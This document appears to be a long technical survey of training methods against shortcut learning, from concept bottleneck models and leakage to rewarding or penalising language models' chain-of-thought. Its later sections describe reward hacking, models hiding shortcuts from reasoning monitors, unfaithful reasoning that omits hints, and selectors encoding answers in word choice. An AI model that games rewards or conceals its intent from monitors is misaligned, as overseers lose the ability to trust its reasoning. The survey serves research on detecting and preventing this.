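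Altered images can also introduce new shortcuts. If training cuts out an object exactly along its outline, the shape of the hole reveals the class. Chang and colleagues therefore removed rectangles, and Dembinsky and colleagues covered the item with a circle. The choice of filler also affects accuracy, and a filler that works for pixels can fail badly for other kinds of input. When Chang and colleagues filled the hole with tiles copied from the background, accuracy on swapped backgrounds was 45.9%, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training. Ying and colleagues tried five fillers for missing boxes and chose a list of −1s, which gave a validation accuracy of 70.7% for sufficiency and alignment together. Shuffling the numbers between boxes gave 46.1%.

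Realistic backgrounds should reduce this problem, but creating them involves other models. *ForAug* (2025) cuts objects out of photographs, fills the gaps, and uses six classifiers to choose among the possible cut-outs. It prefers cut-outs where the classifiers strongly predict the correct class from the object but not from the background. The classifiers learned from the original photographs, so they may rely on the same shortcut. If they associate a hospital tag with pneumonia, this rule would favour a cut-out that includes the tag.

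### When the annotation is wrong

On clothing, as on digits, incomplete masks reduced the gains from altered copies more than the gains from a gradient penalty. In Friedrich and colleagues' test on clothing, training on altered copies raised accuracy by 29.4 points when the masks covered the whole square, but by only 3.4 points when they covered half of it. With the gradient penalty, the gains were 31.1 and 24.2 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining altered copies with an explanation loss, but they did not test this.

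If the mask is in the wrong place, the harm depends on what it covers. Masks on an empty part of the edge barely changed accuracy, because the altered copies lost nothing important. A mask over the real evidence is worse, because training then removes the evidence but keeps the label, which teaches the model that the evidence doesn't matter. Sufficiency is especially vulnerable because it removes everything outside the mask. That is probably why random annotations for sufficiency alone eliminated the whole gain from VisFIS. Teso and Kersting suggest giving altered copies less weight when the annotators may be unreliable.

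## Models built to decide through visible concepts or selected words

People still need a way to find the shortcut when training uses altered inputs. Another proposal makes the explanation part of the decision. The model first produces something people can read, such as scores for named concepts or a few words from a text, and then predicts the label from that alone, so the explanation should be faithful by design.

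### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two stages. The first, $g$, turns an image $x$ into scores $\hat c$ for named concepts, such as "curved beak". The second, $f$, predicts the answer from those scores. Each training image therefore needs concept labels $c$ as well as the correct answer $y$.

Take an invented model that distinguishes marsh finches from hill finches by two concepts. Its probability for "marsh finch" is

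$$p = \sigma\big(4\,\hat c_{\text{beak}} + 2\,\hat c_{\text{wing}} - 3\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A marsh finch has a curved beak and a red wing, but in one photograph the beak is in shadow. The first stage gives 0.2 for "curved beak" and 0.9 for "red wing", so $p=\sigma(-0.4)=0.40$ and the model answers "hill finch". A person who can see the beak changes the 0.2 to 1. Now $p=\sigma(2.8)=0.94$, and the answer is right. The correction fixes this one prediction without retraining.

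There are three ways to train the stages:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising

$$\sum_n \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_n)),y_n\big) + \lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_n),c_{nj}\big)\Big],$$

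where $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, $n$ runs over the images and $j$ over the concepts.

Koh and colleagues tested these on knee X-rays, with ten medical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. For a test with shifted data, they pasted the birds onto backgrounds that matched the species during training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The knee figures are root mean square errors, and the bird figures are percentages of wrong answers.

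| Training | Knees | Birds | Birds, backgrounds reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 48.2 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 | 62.7 |

The concept models made fewer errors on the new backgrounds, although they still got about half of the birds wrong. Several species share each concept, so in training a concept appears against many backgrounds and predicts none of them well. The bottleneck may not explain all of the improvement, since the concept labels are also extra training data. On ordinary photographs, the lowest error, 16.2%, came from a network that learned the same concepts as a side task but did not have to base its classifications on them. The test on new backgrounds did not include that network.

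Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with their true values also reduced the error, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all the concepts were corrected, the independent model improved most, because its second stage had learned from true values. But when joint training gave the concepts too little weight, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

### How a correct entry can produce a wrong answer

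The cause is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain. Suppose marsh finches and hill finches both have curved beaks, so the beak cannot distinguish them. Joint training could still give "curved beak" a score of 0.9 for marsh finches and 0.7 for hill finches. With a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. If the second stage computes the probability of "marsh finch" as $p=\sigma(20(\hat c_{\text{beak}}-0.8))$, marsh finches get 0.88 and hill finches 0.12, so every label is also correct. But if a person sees that a hill finch has a curved beak and replaces its score with 1, the probability rises to 0.98 and the model mislabels the bird, even though the person described the beak correctly.

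Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by giving knee models only one concept each. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while a predictor given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models' concept scores predicted the grade much better than the true concept did, so they must have contained other information. The independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of the true-value predictor.

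Training the two stages separately does not always prevent leakage, however. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to recognise fours and fives in a set of digits that contained neither. The true concept values were therefore always zero and could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second stage trained on the first stage's scores still distinguished them with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The score for "four" varies with how much a digit resembles a four, which gives the second stage some information about which digit it is.

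Leakage grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the label half the time and otherwise leave it to chance, so they give an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. The researchers also tried adding a free unit for the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn that concept, and the other scores still leaked information.

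Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal any of this. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models of simple 3D shapes that both predicted the concepts and the labels essentially perfectly. When they replaced all the scores with true values, one model did as well as a second stage trained on the truth, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. They propose measuring leakage for concept $i$ as

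$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the finch example, with equal numbers of each species, the true concept reveals nothing and the score reveals everything, so the measure is 1. Across eight datasets, its correlation with the accuracy lost under full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It is a useful warning, but a trial with true concept values tests the corrections themselves.

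### Hard concepts

A simple remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. Rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.7 into 1, which destroys the finch code. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the unrounded scores soft concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) supports this with a control similar to the random annotations used to test explanation losses. Shuffling the concept labels reduced the accuracy of a model with hard concepts to about chance, as expected if its predictions depend on what the concepts mean. A label-free model, which doesn't use human concept labels, stayed almost as accurate as before.

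Hard concepts can reduce accuracy, because a model restricted to them can't determine the label if the concepts don't. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that hard models started with far lower accuracy than the paper's soft models, which have a penalty on surplus information, and improved slowly when people corrected only a few concepts. Rounding also doesn't remove all the extra information when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more about an image than one might expect.

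### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

The bird collection has another problem that rounding does little to fix. Koh and colleagues used majority votes to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A network can therefore predict all 112 concepts perfectly by identifying the species and outputting its list of labels, without using any visual information about the beak.

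*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of individual photographs. They matched on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A classifier that received the original annotations identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while popular concept models reach more than 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

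To find one, the researchers varied how much of the image the first stage could use for each concept. They then trained a simple classifier on the finished scores to see how much information about the species those scores contained. The figures are percentages and come from models trained on the species-wide labels.

| View for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
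|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33×33-pixel patch | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 33×33-pixel patch | Joint | 70.6 | 55.0 |
| 9×9-pixel patch | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the extra accuracy came from information outside the local patch. Joint training added more information about the species but made the concepts much less accurate. Rounding the whole-image scores to zeros and ones left species accuracy at 72.6%, because the species-wide lists are still enough to identify the species in that form.

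Small patches did not guarantee that the model used the right body part either. With species-wide labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict body concepts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. This better supervision takes much more work. Someone with a field guide could fill in lists for 200 species with 22,400 entries, whereas labelling all 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million.

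Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone watching the scores would have missed most of what changed the decision. The study did not test corrections, but they could go wrong if the second stage has learned to treat "curved beak" as a sign of the species, because a person's judgement about the beak would then mean something different from what the model learned.

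### Side channels for missing concepts

Many tasks depend on evidence that nobody has named as a concept. To capture it, a side channel passes unnamed numbers from the image directly to the second stage. Koh and colleagues warned that this makes it impossible to correct one concept cleanly, because the side channel may also carry information about that concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the extra information can be harmless if training prepares the model for corrections. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional numbers reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts almost as well and gained more from corrections. Its training included the loss

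$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c,z),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is the side channel and $c$ the true concepts. The second stage thus practises on corrected concepts while the side channel stays as it is. Without this loss, the concepts had much less influence on the second stage. The five largest weights for each species had an average of only 2.0 in common with those of the independent model, compared with 4.3 when the loss was included.

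This loss prepares the model only for a person who corrects every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all the concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average prediction loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Changing some scores while leaving related ones wrong can give the second stage a combination that did not occur in its training.

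They therefore added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the prediction loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to be corrected. The share of sequences with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The average worst increase in loss was already small, at 0.0054, and fell to 0.0004. But averages over many photographs can hide larger errors on single ones, and a person usually corrects one photograph at a time.

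A side channel also weakens the case for using the design against shortcuts. If the background predicts the species, the side channel's unnamed numbers can encode the background, and correcting the concepts will not remove it. Neither study tested this on shifted backgrounds.

### Selecting words before predicting

Text classifiers can work the same way, using words instead of concepts. In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks a small part of the text and a predictor classifies the text from that part alone. The selected words therefore seem to be a faithful explanation of the prediction.

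However, the choice of words can encode the answer. A selector that has read the whole text could pick a full stop when the answer is "yes" and a comma when it is "no". Jacovi and Goldberg described such codes, including ones based on the position or number of the selected words. A yes-or-no answer requires one bit, and choosing one word out of 128 can convey up to seven. When the selector and predictor are trained jointly, the predictor can learn whatever code the selector uses.

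Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, tested for such codes on a fact-checking task, in which the model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The task can't be done reliably without the claim, and a classifier trained on the documents alone reached only 53% accuracy. Holvoet penalised the selector for choosing any word of the claim. To check the selected words, she gave them to an outside predictor, which had been trained on full texts and could not have learned a private code. The table shows validation accuracy for the best run of each kind, in percent.

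| Training | Share of text selected | Share of claim selected | Model's own predictor | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 90 | 87 | 84 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| Claim penalised | 10 | 0 | 82 | 49 |
| Claim penalised | 20 | 0 | 82 | 49 |
| Matched to outside predictor | 10 | 80 | 85 | 73 |
| Matched to outside predictor | 20 | 78 | 89 | 88 |

With a penalty on selecting words from the claim, the model was right 82% of the time even though the selector passed on none of them. The outside predictor did no better than guessing on the same selected words. Unfamiliarity with fragments probably doesn't explain this, since the outside predictor did well on the ordinary selections. The selector must have worked out the answer and encoded it in the words it chose.

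This experiment forced the model away from the honest solution, but some ordinary runs also failed to reach it. Depending on the random starting point, ordinary runs selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, and some that selected only 2–4% still reached 75–77% on the test set. The last two rows show the results of Holvoet's remedy, a penalty on the squared difference between the two predictors' outputs. It narrowed the gap from 7 points to 1 when the model selected 20% of the text, but widened it from 3 points to 12 when the model selected 10%.

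Human rationales could narrow the selector's choice of words, but if the selector matches them only approximately, it could still use that choice as a code to signal the answer to the predictor. Comparing the model's predictor with an outside one is a better way to check for such a code.

### Correcting a concept inside an ordinary network

Unlike pixels, concepts can name a shortcut that has no location, such as the colour cast that a mask could not separate from the clothing. They can also greatly reduce the annotation needed. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) automatically finds and names concepts inside an image model. To correct a classifier of land birds and water birds, a person sorted the five concepts used for each class into bird and non-bird concepts. Removing the non-bird concepts then takes a single decision for the whole model. But part of the shortcut remains if a remaining concept's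 score also contains information about the background.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2023), apply a concept correction to an ordinary network without a bottleneck. As in TCAV, they estimate a direction $h$ among the network's internal activations $a$ that represents the unwanted concept. The explanation loss penalises the slope of the output in that direction:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\big)^2.$$

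The correction depends on how accurately the direction represents the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1=s+n$ and $a_2=n$, where $s$ is 1 if an X-ray has a hospital tag and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated variation. A linear classifier can detect the tag perfectly by computing $a_1-a_2$, whose direction is $(1,-1)$. But adding a tag changes only $a_1$, so the tag's true direction is $(1,0)$. If the network's output is $a_1+a_2=s+2n$, its gradient is $(1,1)$. The product of this gradient with $(1,-1)$ is zero, so the penalty has no effect, even though adding a tag raises the output by 1.

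Dreyer and colleagues warn that directions from regression-based classifiers, such as support vector machines, tend to diverge in this way. In the example, measuring how each activation varies with the tag gives the right direction, because $n$ is unrelated to $s$. But if most tagged patients have pneumonia, the estimated direction will point partly towards signs of the disease, and the penalty will discourage the network from using those signs. Comparing tagged and untagged X-rays with the same diagnosis would reduce this problem.

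Smaller errors in the estimated direction also weaken the penalty. If the estimate is off by an angle $\theta$, the penalty can be zero while the network's sensitivity to the shortcut is still $\tan\theta$ times its sensitivity to whatever the estimate has mixed in. That ratio is 18% at 10 degrees and 58% at 30 degrees. Some concepts, perhaps including the blurred background that TCAV missed, may not have a usable direction. Like the penalty on pixel gradients, this one can miss a response that is flat at the training examples.

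## Training language models on their written reasoning

A language model can describe its decisions in ordinary words, so nobody has to choose a list of concepts or estimate a direction for each one. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or automatic graders can score this text, and developers can use the scores to train the model.

A language model's written reasoning partly explains its answer and partly helps produce it. Each new word depends on the words before it, so in a long calculation the text may hold intermediate results that the model needs. But the answer can also depend on things the text leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models that settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning for show.

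The training usually uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt $x$, each made up of reasoning $z$ and an answer $a$. A grader gives each response a reward $R$, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. On average, the weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-\bar R)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big)\Big],$$

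where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a text and $\bar R$ is the average reward. The reasoning has its own term in this formula, so training changes the reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. A reward that also grades the reasoning might be

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}(a) + \eta\sum_t r_t - \mu\,C(z).$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ scores the answer, $r_t$ scores step $t$ of the reasoning, and $C$ penalises text that reveals a shortcut. The weights $\eta$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the last two. In reinforcement learning, a shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as code that recognises the tests and returns the expected values. Researchers call this reward hacking.

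A grader can mark the step "7 × 8 = 54" as wrong without knowing what happened inside the network. By contrast, the sentence "I will detect the test and return the expected value" is valuable because it shows what the model is about to do. Penalising that sentence makes it rarer, but the model may still be able to take the shortcut without writing it.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Someone can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, so a reward for correct answers gives full credit, although the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A score for each step can penalise the crossing-out.

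According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), Uesato and colleagues (2022) coined the terms "outcome reward model", for a grader that scores the final result, and "process reward model", for one that scores each step. They also found that graders trained only on final results could learn to approximate feedback on the steps. Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that, in mathematics, step-level feedback produced more reliable reward models than feedback on outcomes alone.

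*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common way to turn a process reward model's output into a reward:

$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct}\mid x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $q$ is the grader's probability that step $z_t$ is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. If a solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −1.61, so nearly all of the blame falls on the third step. A reward for the final answer would treat all three alike.

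The form of the score affects what the model learns to write. If the reward were $q$ itself, ten extra trivial steps, each with a probability of 0.99, would add 9.9 to the total, so the model would be rewarded for padding. With the logarithm, the same steps lower the total by 0.10, but the model can raise it by leaving out a doubtful step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-level feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless training also constrains the solution as a whole.

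The bigger problem is the grader. A process reward model is a trained network, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that it can be biased and open to reward hacking, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the grader rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Good graders are also hard to build. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the way researchers generate the training data and the quality of the annotations can distort conclusions about how good the reasoning is.

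Some later methods avoid annotating steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from the correctness of final answers and keeps updating the reward model on the model's new attempts. This saves a lot of labelling but removes the independent human judgement about the steps. A grader trained on outcomes could learn to reject crossing out digits, because that usually gives a wrong answer. But outcomes would not teach it to reject a shortcut that worked on every training problem, just as the labels in DecoyMNIST did not teach a model to reject the gray square.

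Reasoning with a perfect step score could still be unfaithful, because a model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a valid derivation. This does little harm in mathematics, since a reader can check the derivation without knowing how the model found the answer. But in a diagnosis, every statement about the lungs could be correct even though the decision depended on a hospital tag that the text never mentions.

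### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers test for such omissions by giving a model a hint and checking whether its written reasoning mentions it. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If it switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Anthropic researchers ran this test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) summarizes their main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning on outcomes improved these rates modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

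Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint might say that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or that someone had obtained the answer key without authorisation. The table covers the 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. The last two columns give the percentage of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

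| Hint | Cases | Main judge | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contain an answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method first searched for key phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Reasoning that mentioned the professor but gave other grounds for the answer could therefore pass the second method and fail the first, which probably explains much of the gap for expert opinions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that the choice of classifier can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

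With the main judge, the average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. This difference is not evidence that reasoning has become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed between the two studies.

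People who see only the final answer get much less information. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Someone correcting this model from its answers alone would have seen no sign of the hints.

### Why explanations can still predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view of models' explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For instance, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

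$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, and the gain is 30%.

The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. By topic, the gain was lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest for diabetes (42.8%). The conclusions were the same when the researchers used the models' reasoning instead of an explanation written for the user.

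They also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve.

This result is compatible with the hint tests because the two kinds of test cover different cases. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions. In 90 it uses the evidence that its explanation describes, and in the other 10 it follows a hint, which it mentions 3 times. The hint test covers only those 10, so the score is 30%. But the explanations are accurate in 93 of the 100 cases, so on average they help an observer a great deal.

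An explanation can also improve predictions without revealing anything about the model's internal process. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The improvement in predictions fell from 34.2% to 31.2% for Qwen 3 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. Across the five model families, explanations from unrelated models kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. The remainder is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. But most of the gain came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, which improves predictions when different models use similar criteria.

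In human-guided training, explanations need to reveal when a model uses something it should not, including shortcuts peculiar to that model that an outsider could not guess. The hint tests are closer to that situation, but they are artificial, and a model may treat an obvious hint differently from a pattern it learned in training. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure is an average and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A penalty on the reasoning creates such an incentive.

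Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera. The models also had to score the importance of each field or word and suggest changes that would reverse the decision. These explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that changed the records and observed the model's answers did better, but needed many more calls to the model. The researchers then used the models' explanations to choose which changes to try first, which gave similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. An error in an explanation used this way wastes some calls but does not become a training target.

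### A penalty that accidentally reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

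Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To combine these figures roughly, suppose there are 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 89 are mentioned and 11 are not. If the total rises by 26% to 126 and the unmentioned share rises to 36.4%, there are 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned shortcuts at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadruples, while the number of mentioned ones falls by only about 10%. The 61% drop in terminology must therefore partly reflect fewer such words per shortcut, or less talk of shortcuts that the model did not take. The calculation gives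 only the order of magnitude because it treats each suspicious feature as a confirmed shortcut.

Anyone monitoring only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Similarly, guiding a sentiment classifier's attention improved the explanation but did not change how the classifier used words. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop, although one pair of runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models. Such control could make it easier to satisfy a penalty by changing the words.

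An invented coding task shows why the penalty can work this way. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the grader subtracts 2 if it recognises a shortcut. A shortcut always passes the tests, while a genuine attempt passes 40% of the time. The grader recognises 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the others. The expected rewards are:

| Response | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader sees only the code |
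|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 − 0.9·2 = −0.8 | 1 − 0.2·2 = 0.6 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 − 0.2·2 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.2·2 = 0.6 |
| Genuine attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the grader sees the reasoning, taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the most. When the grader sees only the code, the shortcut still earns more than a genuine attempt, but leaving it out of the reasoning brings no advantage. A genuine attempt would be the best option only if the grader recognised more than 30% of shortcuts from the code alone.

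*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a similar result from experiments. Basing part of the reward on a monitor of the agents' reasoning made them more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimisation was light. With stronger optimisation, some misbehaviour remained and the model could learn to hide its intent. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's advice against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its most advanced models.

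The early benefit fits the invented task. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. If unmentioned shortcuts are rare at first, the penalty mainly lowers the reward for mentioned shortcuts relative to genuine attempts, so training favors genuine attempts. Unmentioned shortcuts become dominant only after the model has produced enough of them for training to reinforce. Nobody can tell from the reasoning alone when this happens, because the reasoning appears to improve both before and after.

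### Grading answers and checkable steps

The simplest precaution is to reward only what a grader can verify without trusting the reasoning. For code, the grader can run tests that the model cannot see or alter, and for mathematics it can check the answer or each formal step. Rewording can help a model avoid a penalty on revealing text, but it does not make a false calculation correct.

Grading only outcomes does not show which step went wrong. A long solution with one error gets the same reward as nonsense, and a faulty method that happens to reach the right answer, like crossing out digits, gets full credit. Outcome grading also leaves in place any shortcut that passes the tests. Checking individual steps recovers some of the missing information, but human step labels are expensive and many tasks have few steps that anyone can verify. For example, a grader cannot confirm that a hiring recommendation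 was based on a candidate's experience and not their name. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that combining step and outcome rewards can give the model conflicting signals and is complicated to calibrate.

### Keeping penalties off the reasoning

A second policy is to leave the reasoning ungraded so that it stays useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues found that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking in coding tasks.

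The drawback is that developers cannot directly train away reasoning they dislike, and they forgo the gains that Baker and colleagues saw under light optimisation. They must also be careful how they act on what the monitor finds. If they penalise the actions it flags, mentioning a shortcut is again penalised more than hiding it, even though the penalty is officially for the action. In the invented task, this would bring back the first column of the table. It is safer to repair the faulty test so that the shortcut stops working for every response, whatever its reasoning. Some pressure to hide shortcuts remains, because developers will tend to repair the faults mentioned in the reasoning and miss the others.

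Keeping the grader from seeing the reasoning is also difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which Anthropic exposed reasoning to the reward, in one case in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research argues that such mistakes can make intentional misbehaviour look accidental. If developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model could partly inherit the distortion. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

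The policy protects only reasoning that appears as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The more of a decision that happens outside those steps, the less people can learn about it from a clean record of the text.

### Indirect pressure on the reasoning

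Training can still change a model's written reasoning when the grader sees only the answer. When an answer gets a low reward, the weight update also lowers the probability of the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a model writes "I will special-case the tests" in its reasoning and then mentions this in its final answer. If the grader penalises the answer, both sentences become less likely. The same weights also produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to leave shortcuts out of its answers could start leaving them out of its reasoning too.

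Google's comparison run suggests that this effect can be small, since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant when the grader could not see the reasoning. But the result of a small run may not hold for much longer training, and the effect probably depends on how much the model has to conceal in its answers.

Another source of pressure is a KL penalty, a common addition to the reward that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself:

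$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,a\mid x)}{\pi_0(z,a\mid x)}.$$

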